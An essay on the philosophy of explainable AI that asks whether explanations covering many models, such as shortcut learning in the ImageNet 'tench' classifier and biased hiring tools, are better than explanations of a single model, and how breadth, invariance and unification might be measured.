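# Whether an explanation that covers many AI models is better than one tied to a single model, and how to measure its generality

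## What it means for one explanation to cover several models

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples. Developers choose a general design, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. The most capable models are neural networks with billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a given input leads to a given output. Researchers in explainable AI and interpretability try to explain this, usually for one model at a time, but some explanations hold for several models. The breadth of an explanation is the range of models to which it correctly applies.

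A simple example comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train and test image classifiers. One of its labels is "tench", a kind of fish. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, a family of classifiers that score small patches of a photograph separately and average the scores, so that anyone can trace how much each patch added to the result. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that counted most towards each label. For "tench", these often showed human fingers in front of a greenish background. People tend to photograph this fish while holding it up like a trophy, so fingers predict the label well.

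Suppose someone asks why an image classifier labels a certain photograph "tench". One could fit a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the photograph, to the classifier's outputs until it reproduces them. The tree may match those outputs in fine detail, but it is a copy of that classifier, and another classifier needs another tree. In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, the philosopher Buijsman (2022) instead explains that an irrelevant feature (fingers) went together with the label in the training photographs, and relying on it was the easiest way to gain accuracy. This explanation doesn't refer to a particular network, so it can be true or false of any model that learns from labelled examples.

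Buijsman applies the same answer to a hiring system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs. He names no company, but Amazon's experimental recruiting tool fits the description fairly well. Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the tool learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon removed the effect of such terms but could not rule out that the system would find other ways to discriminate. Dastin's sources were anonymous insiders, and Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. A mostly male pool of applicants does not by itself make being male a predictor of success. The company must also have favoured the men in that pool, and Dastin does not report whether it did. *Shortcut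 Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) supplies that missing step by describing the training data as previous human decisions. It classes the Amazon case as "shortcut learning", together with a network that recognised cows by the grass around them and a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell hospitals apart.

An explanation that covers several models states what the outcome depends on, even if the outcome differs between them. The explanation from correlated features applies only when the training data link the favourable label to men, so it would be wrong to shorten it to "hiring models reject women". Language models that screen résumés now mostly favour women, which does not refute the explanation, because general-purpose models do not learn from one firm's hiring record. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), ten of thirteen models favoured women (by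 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points), two showed no gap, and only the old GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that women's chance of being hired was 14.46% higher than that of otherwise identical men, averaged over its models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that the models' preferences were moved by a common alignment mechanism, meaning later training that shapes a model's conduct.

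### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

This view of explanation comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose 2003 account Buijsman adopts. To explain why an outcome took the value it did, Woodward requires a general rule, called an explanatory generalisation, that links the outcome to a variable, and a statement of the variable's actual value. Both must be at least approximately true. The rule must give the actual outcome for the variable's actual value, and must also correctly give the different outcome that at least one other value would have produced.

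Buijsman illustrates the point with a baseball and a window. "Had the ball flown more slowly, the window would have stayed whole" describes one alternative case. "Glass breaks when an object hits it above a certain speed, and this ball was above that speed" is an explanatory generalisation that lets us work out what would have happened at any speed. The change in speed has to be what Woodward calls an intervention, which alters one variable and leaves the other causes of the outcome alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a randomised experiment as the standard example.

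An explanatory generalisation holds only under a limited range of changes, called its invariance. For example, the force of a spring grows in proportion to how far it is stretched (Hooke's law), but this fails if the spring is stretched too far. Woodward does not require the range to be large. A generalisation that is correct about one alternative case is enough for a minimal explanation.

Buijsman turns the account into a definition for a black-box model, a system that one can feed with inputs and whose outputs one can read, without knowing or using what happens in between. Write b for the model, X₁ for the actual input and b(X₁) for the output that needs explaining. An explanation is then a rule G such that

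G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε, and G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε for at least one other input X₂ with b(X₂) ≠ b(X₁).

Here ε is the tolerated error. In the tench case, X₁ could be a photograph with fingers in it and X₂ the same photograph with the fingers painted over, provided that the classifier's answer changes. When outputs are numbers, ε should be smaller than half the difference between the two outputs. Otherwise, a rule that always gives the value midway between them would pass the test without explaining anything.

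Some popular products of explainable AI do not meet this definition. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect an output, would highlight the fingers but contains no rule about what happens without them. Buijsman still thinks such maps are useful for spotting that something is wrong. The definition also concerns causes inside the program, which can run in the opposite direction to causes in the world. A flagpole causes its shadow, but if a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of the shadow explains the program's output.

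Explanations of a single model differ in how many of its inputs they cover. A local explanation holds for one input and those close to it, and a global explanation holds for the model's inputs in general. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that complete global information about a model is enough to answer every what-if question about particular inputs. For a complicated model, though, that may be far more information than anyone can grasp.

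### Making the model a variable

So far b has stayed fixed, and only the input could differ. But the owner of the tench classifier might ask what the output would have been if the training photographs had included tench without fingers. Training on different photographs produces different parameters, and so a different model, b′, with its own outputs. The rule G(X) describes only b, so it can't be used to predict the outputs of b′. Buijsman therefore treats the model as another variable. G(X) becomes G(b, X), a rule that takes a model and an input and returns the output that this model gives for this input. The test stays the same, except that G(b, X) must match b(X), within the tolerance, for more than one b.

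Buijsman argues that comparing a model with others reveals what its output depends on, just as comparing inputs does, though he agrees that the other models have no effect on it. The comparison is also useful in practice because it suggests adding pictures of tench without fingers to the training set. Räz similarly argues that one can ask why a model gave this output rather than what another model, or other data, would have produced.

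For this to work, the rule has to depend on b's properties. If b were only a name, one could combine twenty decision trees, one for each of twenty classifiers, and call the result G(b, X). It would match all twenty classifiers but make no prediction for a twenty-first. In Buijsman's explanation, the relevant property is a correlation in the model's training data.

That property is not always enough, as a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer receives every pixel, learned to go by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the shape. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures could not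 have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture. Buijsman's explanation refers to what is "easiest" to learn, but that depends on the architecture and, as Geirhos and colleagues add, on the training objective and the optimisation method, so a rule that leaves these out will fail for some models.

Résumé screening is a less artificial case. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) tested several mid-sized open models on 332,044 real job advertisements from India, asking them to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, and Gemma 87.3%. Both models had the same task, so a rule that mentions only the advertisement and the candidates cannot explain the difference.

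An explanation can therefore become more general by covering more inputs or by covering more models, and doing one does not achieve the other. A table that lists every possible input to b with b's output predicts b perfectly but applies to no other model. Buijsman's explanation of the tench case applies to many models but does not predict how one of them labels a photograph of a carp in a bucket. Buijsman counts breadth across models as a merit, though this is open to dispute. He would also measure accuracy across models, by averaging the error over both models and inputs.

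Two studies offer evidence that the explanation from correlated features applies to several image classifiers. Brendel and Bethge masked the image patches that mattered most to their BagNets, then tested four standard networks on the masked images: VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169. This lowered the networks' confidence in their leading answer more than masking random patches did, and more than masking patches chosen by popular attribution methods with full access to the networks. Confidence fell less in the deeper networks, which suggests that they use larger parts of the image. This result concerns ImageNet labels in general, so it supports the claim about fingers only indirectly. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023) comes closer to a direct test. It used web images that contained a suspect feature without the object itself, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird or eucalyptus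 with no koala, and four ImageNet models still labelled them "hummingbird" and "koala". This is good evidence that the feature alone can produce the label in several models, but weaker evidence for the rest of the explanation, that the models came to rely on the feature because it was the easiest one to learn.

### Tools that work on any model

Much of explainable AI is model-agnostic, meaning that its tools work on any model because they need only inputs and outputs. This generality is easy to confuse with the breadth of an explanation. Pratesi and Guidotti's *Model-Specific vs Model-Agnostic Explainers* gives "generalizable explanations" as a synonym for what such tools produce, although "generalizable" describes the tools rather than their explanations.

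LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes the difference plain. To explain how a classifier f labelled a document x, LIME creates many copies of the document with random words missing and runs f on each. It then fits a simple rule g to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the g that minimises

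L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where πₓ measures closeness to x, L measures how badly g matches f in that neighbourhood, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For text, g comes out as a short list of words with weights. The recipe is the same for every classifier, but f appears in the formula, so a different f will in general lead to a different g. The result is also local, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter near one document may not matter elsewhere.

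They applied LIME to competing classifiers that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One classifier was right on 94% of held-out test messages, but LIME's word list for one message showed that it was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The word list describes only how one classifier treated one message. Buijsman's explanation applies here too, since the classifier came to depend on a feature that went together with the label in its training data. That explanation also covers other models, but people reached it by examining the training data after LIME's list gave them a clue.

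### Behavioural and mechanistic explanations

All the explanations above are behavioural. They relate a model's inputs, and sometimes its training, to its outputs, and can be checked by running the model. A mechanistic explanation describes a model's internal parts and how they turn an input into an output.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) studied a behavioural kind of generality that differs from Buijsman's. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pal and colleagues took the steps that one model had written, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted them into other models. On a set of medical calculations, agreement between the models' answers rose from 25% to 66%, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers. Because the inserted text became part of the input,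 the experiment measured how strongly an explanation steers the models that receive it. A rule of the form G(b, X) has to predict what each model does without the inserted text.

A mechanistic explanation that covers several models has to match their internal steps as well as their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the activity inside the model, layer by layer. Four classifiers that all label an empty bird feeder "hummingbird" may reach that answer by different internal steps.

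## Deciding whether a wider explanation is a better one

An explanation that covers many models takes more work to establish than an explanation of one model, because researchers have to check it on each model. Philosophers of science disagree about whether it is a better explanation. Most of their examples come from physics and biology, but their arguments apply to neural networks with little change.

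### The case for breadth

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in the 1980s that to explain is to unify. Science advances our understanding, he wrote, by deriving descriptions of many phenomena "using the same patterns of derivation again and again", which leaves fewer facts that we simply have to accept. Newton's laws, for example, let us derive the fall of an apple and the orbit of the moon by much the same steps. Buijsman's explanation from correlated features similarly uses one argument to account for both the tench classifier and the hiring tool.

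According to *Levels of Explanation Reconceived* (Potochnik, 2010), Kitcher limited generality by "stringency", which requires the cases that fit a pattern to have enough in common. For example, the explanation "the training process produced this behaviour" fits every trained model but does not unify them.

Buijsman holds that a generalisation is better when it applies to more black boxes, so he expects a sentence about correlated features to be a better explanation than a complete table of one model's outputs. A reviewer pointed out that covering more algorithms might not always be good. Buijsman agreed that the other models should be relevant to the one being explained, such as versions of the same algorithm trained on different data or other convolutional networks, but he left defining relevance to later work.

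Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a different reason for wanting breadth. They list properties that make an explanation of a neural network more likely to be true, and unification is one of them. They define it as

Unif(E) = 𝔼[ log( P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ) ],

where E is the explanation, x₁ to xₙ are observations, and 𝔼 is the average over the observations that one would expect if E were true. The fraction compares the probability that E gives to all the observations together with the probability that they would have if they were independent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "co-explanation" for the same logarithm when it concerns the observations that researchers actually made.

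Suppose E implies that two classifiers trained on the same data will either both rely on fingers or both ignore them, with equal probability. Under E, each classifier has a 1/2 probability of relying on fingers, and the probability that both do is also 1/2. If the classifiers were independent, the probability that both do would be only 1/4. If both turn out to rely on fingers, the co-explanation is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 1 bit.

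The formula does not measure breadth, though. An explanation that correctly predicted, with certainty, that each classifier would rely on fingers would be better still, but its fraction would be 1/1 and its score zero, even if it covered a thousand classifiers. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, the explanation's accuracy would count in its favor instead.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate both circuits and sparse autoencoders poorly on unification. Sparse autoencoders are tools that split a network's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers mostly study circuits one by one, and few general principles predict which networks will contain which circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like the building blocks of explanations to recur across models, and also across tasks within one model. Induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence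 of the current word and predict the word that followed it, seem to do both.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count appeal to general laws as a virtue in an explanation. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved, and they write that sciences that look for laws have tended to progress faster. But biology, which they say people often place among the beetle-naming sciences, has also made good progress.

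### Hitchcock and Woodward's objection

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) argue in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that covering more objects does not make an explanation deeper. This is awkward for Buijsman, who bases his own account of explanatory depth on theirs.

For Hitchcock and Woodward, depth is a matter of invariance. An explanation is deeper if its generalisation keeps holding under more changes to the very system whose behaviour it explains, because it then answers more what-if questions about that system. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height of a fall in metres to its duration in seconds:

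h = 4.9 t².

The law stays correct if we drop the object from a somewhat different height. It fails if the height is large compared with the Earth's radius, or if the planet is not the Earth. Newton's laws give, for short falls,

h = ½ (GM/R²) t²,

where M and R are the planet's mass and radius and G is a constant of nature. With the Earth's values this is Galileo's law again. But from Newton's version we can also work out how long the fall would have taken if the Earth had been twice as heavy and no larger (less time, by a factor of √2).

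Perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, according to Hitchcock and Woodward, is to take something the old generalisation treated as a fixed background condition and make it a variable. Merely mentioning the condition is not enough. For example, the formula h = 4.9 t² fails on Mars. Adding "on a planet with the Earth's mass and radius" avoids the error by excluding Mars, but we still can't use the formula to work out what would happen on a heavier Earth.

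They reject generality in the sense of scope, the set of objects or systems that fall under a law. One of their arguments concerns Carl Hempel's older account, in which we explain an event by deriving it from a law and the particular circumstances, which shows that the event was to be expected. A narrow law does this as well as a wide one if the event falls under both. Suppose a law about image classifiers implies that a particular network will answer "tench". That answer was then to be expected, and a wider law that also covers hiring tools cannot make it more expected.

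It is also easy to widen an explanation's scope without improving it. Combining Galileo's law with the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, produces a law that covers both falling objects and gases. But the combined law explains why an object took three seconds to fall no better than Galileo's law alone, because it adds nothing about what the time depends on. Similarly, adding a correct rule about chess programs to the explanation of the tench classifier would make it cover more models without explaining the classifier any better.

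Kitcher could answer that the joint law uses two patterns of derivation and so unifies nothing. Hitchcock and Woodward have two further examples to which that answer does not apply. One is that the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of about three degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. Physicists could use this very broad generalisation in many derivations, but it is unclear what intervention could test it, and slightly different conditions in the very early universe would have made it false. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that it is not an explanatory generalisation. Similarly, a finding that every language model on the market makes a certain mistake would not identify anything that one could change to remove the mistake, however widely the finding held.

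Hitchcock and Woodward's other example compares two hypothetical neural circuits. N1 occurs in animals as different as snails and humans and behaves the same way in all of them, while N2 occurs in only one species of snail. The generalisations about N1 have far greater scope, but both sets of generalisations may hold under exactly the same interventions on neural structure. Hitchcock and Woodward see no reason to call the explanation of N1 deeper merely because more organisms have it. If they are right, a researcher who finds a circuit in one language model and then in thirty others has learned something about the thirty, but that alone does not deepen the explanation of the first.

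They also raise a dilemma for Kitcher, who used unification to decide what counts as an explanation at all. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them fails to get pregnant. Kitcher excluded the pills because an explanation that cites them belongs to a less unified body of explanations than one that cites the man's sex. But if being less unified disqualifies an explanation, Galileo's law explains nothing, since Newton's laws unify more. If a less unified explanation still counts as a shallow one, then so does the explanation that cites the pills. Invariance avoids the dilemma because a generalisation is explanatory if it holds under some relevant intervention, and deeper if it holds under more of them. Similarly, if breadth decided what counts as an explanation of an AI model, a correct account of one network would stop explaining it once someone found a wider account.

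### When another model shows what this one would have been

Buijsman's defence is that another model can be treated as what this model would have been after different training, rather than merely as a different object. Hitchcock and Woodward's own example supports him up to a point. The time an object takes to fall on Mars shows how long it would take to fall on an Earth with the mass and radius of Mars. We can infer this because Newton's law includes mass and radius as variables, and because little else about Mars affects the fall.

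A retrained classifier can serve the same purpose as the Mars example. Suppose we keep the design and random starting parameters of the network that recognises tench by fingers, but retrain it on photographs of tench in the water. The new network is a different model, but only the training data have changed, and Buijsman's explanation refers to a property of those data. If the new network ignores fingers, as the explanation predicts, the explanation has held under an intervention on the training set. Breadth across networks of this sort is invariance, so Hitchcock and Woodward have no objection to it.

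The defence is much weaker for a classifier from another company, with a different architecture, different photographs and a different training objective. Even if both classifiers rely on fingers, the second does not show what the first would have done under any particular change, because the two differ in several ways at once. The résumé experiment with Ministral and Gemma is a harder case, because those two models behaved in opposite ways. Nobody has said which differences in how they were made caused this, so Gemma's choices do not show what a changed Ministral would have chosen.

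For each additional model, we should ask what changes to how the first model was made would have produced the second, and whether the explanation includes every change that matters. If it does, success on the second model adds to the explanation's depth. If it leaves out a change that matters, it will eventually fail on some model, as Galileo's law does on Mars.

Whether a wider explanation is better also depends on what needs explaining. Buijsman asks why the tench classifier relies on fingers rather than on features of the fish. Training produced that reliance, so the training data are among its causes, and a network trained on other data is a proper what-if case. One could instead ask why the trained network labelled one particular photograph "tench". The parameters are then part of the system, and together with the photograph they determine the label. Changing the training data would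 replace the system, so the other network would again be just a different object. Buijsman moves rather freely between these two questions.

Even a rule that is right about many models may be right in the wrong places. Hitchcock and Woodward consider a doctored version of Galileo's law:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁) … (h − hₙ) = 4.9 t².

The equation gives the correct time at each of the heights h₀ to hₙ, where one factor is zero, but it can be very wrong in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day, and require an explanatory generalisation to hold for all changes in some neighbourhood of the actual values. By this standard, a rule that fits twenty well-known models but fails when someone retrains any of them on slightly different data explains none of them. Retraining one model with small changes therefore tests a rule's depth better than trying the rule on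 another developer's well-known model, although it adds less to the list of models covered.

### Part of depth, or evidence of it

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, think that Hitchcock and Woodward's account is incomplete. A generalisation is stable if it holds in many background circumstances, and they argue that an unstable one can be improved in two separate ways. The first is to replace it with a broader generalisation, which holds wherever the old one did and in further circumstances. The second is to make it more guiding by adding a condition that it depends on but did not state.

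"Gene g causes risk-taking" is broader than "gene g causes bungee-jumping", because a carrier who cannot afford bungee-jumping may drive recklessly instead. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is more guiding than the same claim about cholesterol in general, because high-density cholesterol is mostly harmless, but it is not broader, because the two claims hold in exactly the same cases.

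Blanchard and colleagues argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's account accommodates guidance but not breadth. Pregnancy can cause a pulmonary embolism (a blockage in an artery of the lung) by causing thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis, so "thrombosis causes embolisms" is broader than "pregnancy causes embolisms". But the broader claim doesn't let us answer more what-if questions about a particular patient. We can use it to work out what would have happened to her without the thrombosis, and the narrower claim to work out what would have happened without the pregnancy.

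Buijsman reuses the gene and cholesterol examples and presents breadth and accuracy as two aspects of Hitchcock and Woodward's invariance. If Blanchard and colleagues are right, only accuracy comes from Hitchcock and Woodward, and Buijsman's preference for breadth then needs a separate justification. Blanchard and colleagues offer the justification that a broad explanation shows the outcome was more or less bound to happen, however the details had turned out.

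Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, uses a similar idea to measure depth and gives an example from astronomy. A line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One can derive this from a general theorem about rotation, which uses the whole of Newton's second law and also shows how the areas would change if another force pushed the planet sideways. Newton's own geometrical proof assumes only that the force on the planet, whatever its strength, points towards the sun and changes the planet's motion in that direction.

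Hitchcock and Woodward's measure cannot rank these two explanations, because each holds under some changes that the other does not cover. Imbert prefers the geometrical proof because, by leaving out irrelevant details, it shows that the areas would stay equal even if gravity were stronger or weaker. In his view, an explanation is deeper if it identifies a larger range of circumstances that leave the outcome unchanged. He grants that the general theorem is more useful for controlling the system.

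Other models can supply such circumstances. If the four ImageNet networks that labelled an empty bird feeder "hummingbird" differ in depth and design, this suggests that those differences do not cause the error. This is information about each network that would be hard to get by studying that network alone. A hundred networks making the same error but differing only in their random starting parameters would show only that the starting parameters are not responsible.

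Covering more models does not by itself make an explanation better on any of these accounts. For Hitchcock and Woodward, covering another model helps if the model differs in a variable that the explanation includes and the explanation still holds for it. For Imbert, it helps if the model differs in something that the explanation leaves out and the outcome stays the same. Buijsman's claim is therefore true of many wide explanations, but they are better because they include more of what makes models behave differently, or because they show what makes no difference, rather than because they are wide.

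Finding that an explanation also holds for another model, even one that is no different in any relevant way, makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke or a mistake in the analysis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have this kind of benefit in mind when they treat unification as a sign of truth. Hitchcock and Woodward's objection does not apply to it, since a true explanation may be shallow. But narrow scope is not always evidence that an explanation is false. N2 may occur in only one snail because no other animal happened to evolve it, and researchers may know a circuit from only one model because they have not looked for it elsewhere.

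### What generality leaves out

Potochnik points out that the more general an explanation is, the less information it gives about any one system, other things being equal. Each added detail reduces the range of systems the explanation covers. Giving less information can be an advantage. A cube with sides slightly shorter than an inch passes through a square hole one inch across but not through a round hole of the same diameter. The reason is geometrical, and a list of every atom in the cube would obscure it. Leaving the atoms out also tells the reader that they don't matter.

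An explanation gets worse when it becomes more general by leaving out something that matters. The most general explanation of why a room went dark is that someone switched off the light, or the bulb burned out, or night fell, or someone drew the curtains, and so on. This covers every dark room, but we learn almost nothing from it about why a particular room went dark. The explanation "Something in the data, the architecture or the training objective made the classifier answer 'tench'" has the same defect.

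Potochnik also claims that two explanations can be general in different ways. Biologists may explain why humans evolved large brains by how genes spread through the population, or by the advantage that large brains gave in a certain environment. The genetic explanation applies wherever inheritance and selection combine in the same way, even if a different environment produced the advantage, while the environmental explanation applies wherever the advantage is the same, even if the genes differ. Each covers cases that the other does not, so neither is simply wider.

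Explanations of AI models can differ in the same way. The explanation from correlated features covers many architectures but requires a certain kind of training data. Geirhos and colleagues' explanation of why a convolutional network could not tell stars from moons by their location covers many sets of training pictures but requires a certain kind of architecture. Someone who can change the data but not the architecture will want the first explanation, and could not choose between the two by counting the models each one covers. Potochnik concludes that the right type of generality always improves an explanation, and that the research interests behind the question determine which type is right.

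### Agreement between models and patterns in the world

Some people study a model to learn about what its data describe. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, distinguishes four things an explanation might be about: how the output changes close to one input, how the model turns inputs into outputs in general, what would have to change in an input to get a different outcome, and how the model captures real patterns in the data. An explanation of the last kind has to be robust, which for Hancox-Li means that several methods, at least partly independent of each other, lead to the same explanation.

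Models that predict equally well often fail this requirement. Hancox-Li cites work by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin on predicting criminal reoffending, which used data connected to COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use for this purpose. They found that among almost equally accurate models, those that relied less on race relied more on criminal history. Someone who examined only one of these models might correctly report that race is unimportant to it, but would be wrong to conclude that race is unimportant in the data.

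The case for robustness rests partly on how unlikely it is that several independent methods would all mislead us. If three such methods each have a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that all three do is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But models that learn from the same data are not independent, and Hancox-Li leaves open how far equally good models can count as even partly independent. For example, any number of tench classifiers might use fingers as evidence of a tench. Fingers do predict a tench in the photographs, but only because anglers are holding the fish, so the shared result would teach us about anglers rather than about tench.

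Agreement of this kind also differs somewhat from breadth. Hancox-Li wants different models to yield the same explanation, whereas a broad rule may cover models that disagree. For example, a rule that correctly derived both Ministral's preference for men and Gemma's preference for women from the models' training would be very broad, although neither preference would be a robust finding about job applicants.

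Hancox-Li's other reason is ethical. An organisation that can choose between equally accurate models can choose the one whose explanation looks best, for example one in which race and gender seem to play no part. An experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani suggests that this would work. They generated several explanations of one black-box model that predicted whether to release defendants on bail. People found the explanations that left out race and gender much more acceptable, though all the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well. The experiment varied only the explanation, but Hancox-Li worries that an organisation could mislead people in the same way by choosing among models, even if its explanation is entirely accurate.

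### Single models and general laws

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers the objection that interpretability studies particular models, so its results need not carry over to others. He distinguishes nomothetic research, which looks for general laws, from idiographic research, which describes individual cases. He accepts the objection if interpretability is idiographic. But the field's stated aims are mostly nomothetic, and he adds that general results would make its work far more manageable.

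To support this, he quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who helped found mechanistic interpretability. They wrote in 2020 that if networks largely share their features and circuits, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features. If not, researchers would have to pick a few especially important models "and hope they stop changing every year", and models have kept changing. This gives a research field good reason to look for explanations that transfer, because they save work. But it does not show that an explanation of one model improves when it turns out to fit another, and an engineer responsible for only one model can reasonably ignore that benefit.

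The other objection is that automation will make generalising unnecessary, because if software can quickly find the circuits in any new model, researchers won't need to guess from old ones. Trott accepts that automated tools could reduce the need for such guesses. He replies that a theory of generalisation is essentially an account of what makes two models alike or different, and that such an account would itself be progress. Automation would also produce vast amounts of data about individual models, and researchers would need a vocabulary for describing how the models agree and differ.

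A more practical reply is that no tool can examine a model that does not exist yet or whose owner keeps its parameters secret, so anyone making decisions about such models must reason from others. Trott warns that the available models are a poor basis for this, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes, not to represent the range of possible models.

### Which models each purpose calls for

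If the right kind of generality depends on what one wants to know, anyone proposing an explanation should decide what it is for before counting the models it covers. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate this with embolisms. A scientist who wants to make embolisms rarer in the whole population should look for a broad cause such as thrombosis. A doctor designing a test for pregnant women needs to know under what conditions pregnancy leads to an embolism, and gains little from a generalisation that also covers smokers.

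Someone who contests a single decision, such as a refused loan, is closer to the pregnant patient. She needs to know what in her application would have changed this model's answer, and knowing that other banks' models work the same way doesn't help her. If she asks whether the refusal was justified, the scope widens to the models the bank could have used instead. Hancox-Li expects people without technical training to take an explanation as a justification, and argues that giving them one reason is misleading if a hundred equally good models would have given others.

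Someone repairing a deployed model needs to ask what-if questions about that model and the versions of it they could produce by changing its data or training. Buijsman's defence is strongest for this task, and a narrow explanation that states its conditions is more useful than a broad one that doesn't. Models from other developers are useful mainly as a source of ideas. Hancox-Li would add that one model is enough to check that the calculations run as intended, but that someone who wants the next version to predict better should look for patterns that are really in the data.

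An explanation used to predict how an unreleased model will behave can rely only on what people know about the model in advance, perhaps its size, its training method and something about its data. A description of a circuit in an existing model does not help unless a further rule connects such circuits to those properties. The explanation should have held for models on either side of the new one in each property that matters, but this is often impossible because developers tend to make the new model larger than any before it. The prediction is then like applying Galileo's law of falling bodies to a drop from a much greater height than anyone has tried, so it is especially valuable to know why the rule has held so far and what would make it fail.

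A regulator has to consider a whole class of systems, including ones no researcher has studied, so breadth matters most, but the harm from being wrong about the exceptions matters too. Blanchard and colleagues describe a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and makes others worse, and doctors cannot tell in advance which. "The treatment causes recovery" covers more of the cures, but "the treatment causes recovery in patients with the first variant" is safer to act on. A regulator who only wants to decide which hiring tools to inspect can use a broad rule that is sometimes wrong, but one who wants to ban tools without inspecting them needs a rule that states where it applies.

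To learn about the world from models, researchers need models that are unlikely to share the same errors. Models with different architectures can still share errors if they were trained on the same records. The pneumonia detector had learned to tell hospitals apart, and other networks trained on the same X-rays could well have produced the same results. Researchers studying pneumonia should compare models trained on data from different hospitals, then test any shared findings with patients rather than with more models.

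## Stating an explanation so that it can be applied to another model

Testing whether an explanation covers a second model means applying it to that model, and the explanation's wording often makes this impossible. For example, language models have attention heads, components that draw information from other words in the text. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott points out. "Head 4 in layer 3 attends to the previous word" may therefore be true of one model, but head 4 in another may do something quite different.

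Clarke (2016) gives an example from outside computing of what a reusable explanation needs, in *The explanatory virtue of abstracting away from idiosyncratic and messy detail*. Suppose the smallest dose of mescaline that makes a mammal hallucinate depends on its species, sex and body mass. One rule gives this threshold for every mammal, as a function t(species, sex, mass), while another gives it only for humans, as t(sex, mass). Both can explain why a woman called Eve hallucinated, but only the first also works for a rhesus monkey called Mojo.

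The rule for all mammals can also be applied to Mojo because it uses only species, sex and mass, and he has all three. A rule that used Eve's profession could not be applied to him because he has no profession.

A reusable rule also states when it applies. Clarke's rule holds only if no other cause of hallucination is present, so we can't use it on a monkey that has also taken LSD. The rule should also state its range of doses. Clarke describes another rule that covers all mammals, but only at doses up to 1 mg or between 5,000 and 5,001 mg. That rule covers as many animals as the original but leaves out nearly every dose anyone would ask about.

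Finally, we must be able to calculate Mojo's threshold from the rule before anyone has measured it. If t contains a formula for the effect of body mass, we can weigh a monkey and calculate its threshold. A list of thresholds by species wouldn't help until someone had tested rhesus monkeys.

A researcher who measures a new threshold for each species reuses only the form of the explanation, which is that every mammal has some threshold and hallucinates at any dose above it and at none below it. An animal that hallucinated only at medium doses would still refute this. But the threshold is a free number that the researcher must fit to each species, and the more free numbers a form has, the less it rules out. "Some decision tree reproduces this classifier's outputs" has so many that it is true of practically any classifier. Anyone who reports that an explanation holds for a second model should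 therefore say which numbers they carried over from the first model and which they fitted again.

### How abstract the variables should be

Variables that exist in many models tend to be abstract, and they can be too abstract. Philosophers discuss how abstract an explanation should be using Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has been trained to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet target. "It pecked because the target was scarlet" is too narrow, because it suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was red" is better. It is also more abstract, since red includes shades other than scarlet.

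Woodward accounts for this preference by requiring causes to be "proportional" to their effects, meaning that different values of the cause should go with different values of the effect. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the narrow explanation can also meet this requirement if we restate it as "the target was scarlet rather than cyan", since scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking.

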